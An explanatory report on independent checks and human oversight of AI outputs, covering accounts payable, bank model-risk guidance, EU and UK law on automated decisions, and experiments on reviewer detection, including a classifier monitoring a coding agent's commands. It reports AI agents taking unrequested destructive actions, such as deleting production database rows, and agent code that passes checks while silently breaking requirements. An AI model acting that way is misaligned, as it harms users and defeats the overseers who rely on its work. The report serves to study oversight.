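An AI may post reconciliations by itself when its confidence is above a threshold, as in COSO's auto-posting example. Whoever can change that threshold controls how many reconciliations a person reviews. A manager under pressure to clear the queue could lower it a little each month, and the process would appear more efficient. COSO lists such "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting.

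Several people must approve any change to the threshold. The company also logs the evidence, samples postings after the change to check their accuracy, and monitors the model's behaviour for changes. COSO recommends similar controls for prompts and the data sources a model consults, including a version history and a rollback plan.

COSO advises against letting the same employee configure an AI system and approve its outputs. That employee could set the system to accept invoices from a fictitious supplier and then approve them. The roles need to be separate even when employees are honest, because someone who has just rewritten a prompt will be inclined to read its results favourably.

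Requiring approval for changes can catch an error that would otherwise recur. The approval becomes a formality if the AI proposes a new prompt, tests it and writes the summary that the approver reads. It is better to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their results with answers that people have established from the source records. In COSO's expense-monitoring example, people test a retrained model alongside the previous version, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off before the change goes live.

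Vendors can change a model without asking any of these people. In another COSO case, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. A vendor's update to the software that reads scanned text made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team returned to the earlier version within 24 hours. However, a quarterly check can leave a fault undetected for almost three months.

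### Reconciliation with outside evidence

Reconciliation compares the company's books with records that the AI had no part in producing. A bank statement shows payments that differ from the ledger. The warehouse's record of goods received shows which invoices are for goods that never arrived. A supplier's statement can show that the company lost an invoice or paid it twice.

Each of these can test only the figures it contains. None of them shows how the company divided the total into cost and tax, so the misread tax passes all three. A supplier statement that lists tax separately would expose the error.

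Outside evidence is especially valuable when the AI has left something out. COSO describes a team whose AI used past invoices to record accruals, which are expenses entered before the invoice arrives. When one supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and left out the monthly expense. A reviewer of the AI's outputs would have had no entry to reject. The team found the gap at month end, when it compared costs with what it expected, but it closed the books late and had to make an adjustment the following month. It then set variance thresholds that trigger a human investigation.

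That comparison worked because the expected cost came from a separate source. If the same AI had also forecast the month's costs from the same billing pattern, both figures would have been too low and matched. A company weakens its bank reconciliation in a similar way when one AI reads the statement, matches the payments and explains the differences. COSO advises companies to redo such reconciliations manually from time to time.

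### Logs

A log is mainly useful after someone has found an error, because it helps the company identify other cases affected by the same fault. It seldom prevents the error itself. For example, if a clerk discovers that the AI misread the tax layout on an invoice, a log of the supplier, date and model version lets a colleague list every invoice the AI handled in the same way, so the company doesn't have to open them all.

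For uses with significant impact, COSO recommends recording enough detail to support an investigation, such as the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, settings and plug-ins. It also recommends that reviewers' reasons for an override be attached to the transaction. It warns against recording so much that the paperwork cancels the efficiency gains.

The software around the AI should write the log and store it where neither the AI nor its operators can edit it. An AI's own account of its work, such as "checked against purchase order", may be wrong, like any of its other outputs. A record that the system opened purchase order 4417 at 10:32 is better evidence, though it does not prove that the AI read the order correctly.

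Someone also has to look at what a check reports. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error, Advisor.ca reported. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

### Validation and real outcomes

Validation tests whether a model works as intended, rather than whether one invoice is right. US bank supervisors have the longest record of written advice on it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

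The Federal Reserve and OCC said that effective challenge of a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. They were wary of leaving this challenge to the model's users, who may say little if the model hardly affects their results and are less likely to question an error that benefits them. A lending team, for example, will soon complain about a model that rejects good customers, but may not notice one that approves too many bad ones. Validators should therefore generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes validation.

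In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that document with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the people who provide it need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
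| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence and standing |
| How to judge validation | By actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as one support | By the rigour and effectiveness of the review, rather than by organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
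| Banks it mainly addresses | All banks under the two agencies, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Status | Principles and supervisory expectations | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The two documents differ less on independence than the change in wording suggests. The Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence was "not an end in itself". The documents differ more on how often banks should review models and what happens if banks ignore the advice. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

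SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for them through their own risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of both.

The OCC's November framework, which includes a component on internal audit and independent challenge, partly fills the gap. In it, the OCC tells examiners that uses with higher consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that banks need not use it to assess themselves.

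Banks can still expect questions. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants supervisors to have more power to act on what they find, and has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

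The supervisors' advice to compare outputs with real outcomes applies outside banking, whatever its legal status. A lender can check whether the borrowers its model considered safe repaid their loans. Many errors in accounts payable have no such outcome to reveal them, so someone must establish the right answer from the source records. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and clerks correct 10 and change nothing else. If the company treats every approved invoice as correct, it will measure an error rate of 1% instead of the true 5%, because it is comparing most of the AI's outputs with themselves.

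Few experiments have tested whether independence improves checking. One of them, a field experiment in Gujarat, India, changed how environmental auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

### Complaints and appeals

People affected by a decision often know things that the company's records do not contain. A supplier knows that it delivered the missing pallet, and an insurance claimant knows that the doctor's letter exists. Their complaints can expose an error that every internal check missed, including a fault in the records that all those checks relied on.

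But a low number of complaints is weak evidence that errors are rare, because people complain mainly about errors that they notice and that hurt them. The supplier in the misread-tax example had nothing to complain about, and a supplier that is paid twice may stay silent.

An AI can undermine the complaints process as a check if it answers complaints using the same record the decision was based on. If it files forty complaints about one new form under forty separate customers, people may miss the pattern, so someone should also be able to search the complaints without using the AI's categories. Whoever decides an appeal needs to see what the person wrote and the original documents, and needs the power to reverse the decision. There are separate legal tests for whether such a review counts as human.

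### The power to stop the system

Correcting wrong outputs one at a time does little good while a fault is producing thousands more. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, a bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them.

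Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human involvement. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is harder to ensure than authority. Quimbee recounts that Knight continued to send orders while its technology staff tried to identify the problem. By the time people understood the fault, they could no longer prevent most of the damage.

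It should be possible to stop the AI system without first diagnosing the problem or relying on the AI's cooperation. An alarm that goes off when the AI reports low confidence won't go off when the AI is confident but wrong. Cancelling an AI agent's access to the bank account is more reliable than telling it to stop paying invoices. The person who can stop the system also should not need permission from a manager whose targets depend on keeping it running.

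A company that stops the system must still pay its suppliers. Morrison Foerster notes that, for more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system, continue the work and recover. Bainbridge's point about lost skills applies here too. If no one remembers how to process an invoice without the AI, people will hesitate to stop it, even when they know it has a fault.

### What independence costs

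Proper checks take money and clerks' time, and a second approval can delay an urgent payment or a needed correction to the AI. In a firm with two people in accounts, one of them may have to configure the system, approve its outputs and reconcile the bank account.

The Federal Reserve and OCC said that small banks with few models could use much simpler measures, and the OCC has since clarified that its guidance does not require community banks to validate models every year. These lighter requirements save small banks money but don't make their models less likely to be wrong.

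Independent reviewers can also know less about a model than the people who built or use it, and they need time to learn the data and the business. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that developers and users could do some validation most effectively, provided that an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. The Federal Reserve's newer emphasis on rigour over structure has the same justification. A well-informed colleague who reworks the cases may find a fault that a separate department would miss if it signed whatever it received. However, outsiders have to examine the work to judge its rigour, while an organisation chart is enough to show them the reporting lines. A company that gives up structural separation therefore needs better evidence that its reviewers find errors.

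COSO also argues that AI can help check AI, for example by comparing the outputs of several models to detect inconsistency or drift. This makes it affordable to check every invoice. The main objection is that models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC gave a similar warning about older models, telling banks not to be too reassured when a model and its benchmark agree. COSO notes that AI monitoring systems need monitoring too. A second model can therefore usefully supplement a source record or a hard limit, but is a poor replacement for either.

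Human approval alone also provides little assurance about AI-assisted work. The OCC discloses that it prepared its November framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. By COSO's distinction, the value of that review depends on whether the person checked the draft against anything else.

Some independent checks cost little and need no extra staff. A small firm's owner can set a daily payment limit at the bank, read the statement in the bank's own app, and store original invoices where the AI has read-only access. Re-performance and validation cost far more because they take skilled people's time, so a firm that cannot afford much of either has good reason to let its AI recommend payments but not make them.

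## What the law counts as real human review

In the EU, organisations generally may not leave important decisions about people to a machine alone. Human review can exempt a decision from this restriction, but only if the review is real.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces legal limits on solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. The current rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

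Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It covers the automatic refusal of an online loan application and hiring without any human involvement. It usually does not cover paying a supplier's invoice, because the GDPR protects individuals rather than companies.

Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human review can therefore happen before a decision, so that Article 22 does not apply, or afterwards on request. Review on request helps only people who realise that something went wrong and object.

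In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on what counts as human involvement. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Rijo notes that Article 22 still applies if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

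Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, reports that no one disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The question was whether a score alone could be a decision. According to the law firm TLT, the court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that someone else "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into a contract.

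The court was concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. An applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Another law firm's commentary, Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

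After SCHUFA, the test is how far a bank's refusal depended on the score, so an employee's signature is not enough to show real human review. The court did not set a percentage, and frequent agreement with the score is hard to interpret. Clerks who follow the score in 97 of 100 cases may be rubber-stamping it, or they may have checked every file and found the score right 97 times. The ruling does not settle how to treat a bank whose clerks review carefully but nearly always agree with the score.

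Courts can also look at the review itself. Uber argued that people had reviewed its decisions about drivers, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on the facts that these reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency that studies working conditions. *Uber judgment*, a comment on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision.

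Uber's later and much larger fine is less informative about the quality of review. The Dutch regulator acted on complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator therefore did not need to decide how much intervention would have been enough. Uber has appealed. It maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report on Euronext.

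### Duties under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made once an organisation's process is in place. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also regulates how developers design "high-risk" AI systems for human oversight. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A system that only reads supplier invoices would normally not be covered.

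The main duty under Article 14 falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the customer to put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
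- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must under Article 26 follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider's and deployer's duties fall on the organisations themselves, not on the individual reviewer.

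Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not properly address the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on AI. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not control how many loan files the bank gives each employee.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness, but less so against a close lookalike in a blurred photograph, who may fool both reviewers.

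Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment published in July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready. The amendment also softened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have a certain level of AI literacy, and governments are to support them in developing it instead.

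According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems that reach the market before the postponed compliance date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A credit-scoring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

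### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS gives the most detailed European advice on these conditions, but that advice is not legally binding. The EDPS's September 2025 paper examines mistaken assumptions about oversight and does not interpret the law.

One of these assumptions is that reviewers with the authority to override a system are free to use that authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

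The EDPS warns that explanations may not help reviewers find errors. An explanation of how a system handles routine cases may not show that it is unsuited to an unusual one, and can make the reviewer too confident. The EDPS also says human review cannot compensate for a poor system, because many of the system's errors will be subtle.

The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition depends partly on the employer, since a target for closing cases gives reviewers a reason to approve them quickly. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

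In May 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. They should be able to halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Institutions should record and analyse every override, and periodically test how people decide without the system's help. They should also insert anomalies where this would harm no one, and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

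Some of these items would be easy to satisfy on paper. The EDPS does not suggest a figure for the maximum workload, so an institution that allows 500 cases a shift could still satisfy that item. The EDPS is firmer about systems that need frequent human intervention to work correctly, which it says should not go into production until someone has fixed them.

The European texts agree on much of what makes a review real, but differ in how much they specify.

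| What the reviewer needs | 2017 guidelines on the GDPR | AI Act | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To override an output and interrupt the system | To override an output and halt the whole system |
| Competence | To change the decision | Competence and training, with awareness of automation bias | Expertise in the field and practice on known failures |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | A maximum workload per shift |
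| Access to information | All the relevant data | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Reasons for each decision, its underlying grounds and a confidence score |
| Freedom to disagree | Implied by the power to change the decision | Power to disregard any output | No reprisals for stopping the system |

Under California's rules on automated decisions, a reviewer should similarly know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The duties in these rules apply from January 2027.

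A reviewer's authority and competence are the easiest to document, through a job description and a training record. Whether the reviewer has enough time and is free to disagree depends on daily management, and the AI Act is least specific about these two conditions.

A loan officer who sees only the income that the AI extracted from a payslip is not an independent control, even with good training, full authority and plenty of time. The guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" comes closest to requiring that the officer see the payslip itself.

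### The UK's different approach

The UK has kept the concept of meaningful human involvement but changed its consequences. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. Stricter rules remain for especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

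*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. If that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. A lawyer's summary published by Chambers, a legal directory, adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome.

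Under the EU rule, a lender whose staff approve whatever the system recommends has a strong reason to claim that their review is real, because otherwise the decisions may be unlawful. A UK lender can more often admit that its process is automated and provide the safeguards. Admitting this is more honest than a token review, but the approach shifts some of the work of finding errors to the applicants who complain.

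UK organisations do not yet apply the concept of meaningful human involvement consistently. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about hiring tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

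### Green's objection

All these rules assume that people can oversee an automated system under the right conditions. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasised human discretion or required human input to be meaningful. Few cited evidence that oversight protects people, and those that discussed the evidence usually expressed doubts.

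Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The evidence comes largely from experiments. Green also argues that requiring review that does not work can do harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Suppose a lender would reject a model that gets 5% of decisions wrong, but approves it because managers expect reviewers to catch 80% of the errors, leaving only 1% of decisions wrong. If the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 4% of decisions will still be wrong.

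Green argues that the policy also lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility for a faulty algorithm onto the low-level employees who are supposed to oversee it. The EDPS shares this concern. If a reviewer misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, rather than why the reviewer failed to stop the error.

Whether a weak review does harm depends on what would happen without it. If the organisation would use the system anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in five is better than none, as long as false alarms do not cancel the benefit. Green's objection is much stronger if managers or legislators accept the system because they were promised review.

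He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. If it lacks that evidence, it should not build the algorithm into human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after the justification was approved.

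This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. US bank supervisors' "effective challenge" is similar, but mainly concerns whether the model works, not whether its reviewers catch errors. Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no equivalent of democratic approval. Its board could ask for the same evidence, but may also want the savings from using the system. Results from other workplaces might not apply to the lender, so it may need a trial in which reviewers check the system's recommendations before any of them affect applicants. A small firm would struggle to pay for such a trial.

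### Keeping a person responsible

Green himself describes several reasons to involve people regardless of how many errors they catch. Fixed rules cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances, such as an applicant whose income fell during medical treatment and has since recovered. Some scholars argue that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. People also tend to see algorithmic decisions as less fair and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

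Discretion can also let in bias and arbitrary treatment, and Green cites evidence that algorithms sometimes make more accurate and consistent predictions than public servants. But someone who wants to contest a decision still needs a person who can listen and change it, and someone has to be accountable for the result. Meeting these needs doesn't require a clerk to approve every output. The accountable person could be an executive with the power to replace the system, which clerks rarely have.

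Some financial supervisors have reached a similar view. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, doubted that checking individual outputs was adequate. They thought it more important to make someone accountable for the whole process. In June, the FSB began consulting on 12 proposed "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

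Practitioners have raised related concerns in a consortium that the Bank of England runs with the UK's financial conduct regulator. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from February, which do not represent the views of either regulator, record that one member expected some errors to become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, rather than only its outputs. In June, according to the Bank of England, members said that firms widely rely on a human in the loop even though this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested using exercises that test how a system responds to unexpected data more often.

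Accountability for the whole process includes deciding in advance how to stop it. In February, some members warned that a kill switch could disrupt critical services, for example by delaying payments across the financial system.

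## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

Green's doubts about human oversight rest largely on experiments, and researchers have since run more. In an experiment, unlike in daily work, researchers usually know the right answers, so they can directly measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people screen an AI's actions. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer to approve individual actions. Auto mode instead uses a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous ones.

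Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

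Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to only 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands (5%) that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some errors are harder than others for every checker to catch.

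Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

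Records of ordinary use suggest that inattention also occurs outside tests with paid participants. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Users are evidently willing to disagree with Claude when they have something substantial to consider. The comparison is imperfect because developers can reject a plan they dislike even if it contains no error.

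Agreement rates are just as hard to interpret outside software. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites research on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate covers all predictions, so it does not measure how often users accepted a wrong one.

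Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

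These were real projects, which partly answers the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. However, Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so developers who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible if people review more carefully when the stakes are higher, but Anthropic's experiment did not vary the stakes.

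### Why people miss rare errors

Anthropic's testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. They may have grown tired, as Bainbridge would have expected, or learned from dozens of harmless prompts that reading them was a waste of time, but the study cannot separate these explanations. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

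In visual search experiments, a person looks through a crowded picture and reports whether a target object is there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one picture in ten contains one.

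One reason is that people stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that they inspect less of each picture before answering "no", so they are faster but often never look at the target. In eye-tracking studies of radiologists, incomplete searches like this accounted for more than a third of missed cancers.

People also demand stronger evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms. Under signal detection theory, a reviewer could behave this way without being lazy.

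Suppose each invoice gives a clerk an impression of how suspicious it looks. The impressions from correct invoices follow a bell curve, and those from wrong invoices follow the same curve, shifted up by two standard deviations. Because the curves overlap, the clerk has to choose a level of suspicion at which to stop an invoice. If the clerk considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, the best rule is to stop an invoice only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. With a share p of invoices wrong, that level is:

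1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p)

standard deviations above the average correct invoice. The results depend heavily on p.

| Share of invoices that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The clerk can tell right from wrong equally well in every row. If 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, the clerk in the 5% row misses 34 errors and raises 6 false alarms, or 40 mistakes in total. Keeping the level from the first row would reduce the misses to 8 but produce 151 false alarms. That would be the better choice if a missed error cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. But if suppliers complain about every delayed payment and nobody hears about the misses, the clerk will learn to stop fewer invoices.

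How often reviewers catch an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the research paper on the game, found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A clerk who finds misread totals every day may still overlook a kind of error that occurs twice a year.

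Checking an invoice differs from searching a picture because the clerk knows where to find the tax. Some misses in the laboratory are also hasty responses that people would correct if they could. Rarity probably does not explain all of Anthropic's result, because the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had seen a long run of harmless prompts.

More people or more time may not solve the problem. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing participants to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

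### Checking figures copied from a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave people a task much closer to checking invoices. Their 2,784 participants, recruited on a website for paid online tasks, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made with similar reports.

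The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Errors were therefore common, unlike in the visual search experiments. The catch rate depended mainly on the kind of error.

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
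| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants still had to understand how the rules applied to the table. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. For one table, judging the suggestion required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The suggestion was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Similarly, a clerk who doesn't know how tax works on an unusual invoice could approve a wrong figure or change a correct one.

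Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to enter the figure made fewer corrections, missing more errors but also raising fewer false alarms, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Many approval screens also require more work to reject than to approve, with a form to fill in instead of a single click.

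Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was small or because participants were already doing their best. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. The sceptics raised more false alarms but were still more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference.

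The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's suggestions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 69% miss rate on the hardest errors came from deferring to the AI. People might have done just as badly if they had looked up the figures themselves.

### Confidence and silent defects

With the emissions tables, participants could compare the AI's answer with figures on the same screen, but someone who reviews a program often has to devise a test that would expose the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two others, where it failed the supplied checks, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, where it passed the checks but violated a requirement. The researchers had told participants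 that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. On 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would learn little from asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better indicator, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

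In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the required checks, but their extra checks often could not have found the defect. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

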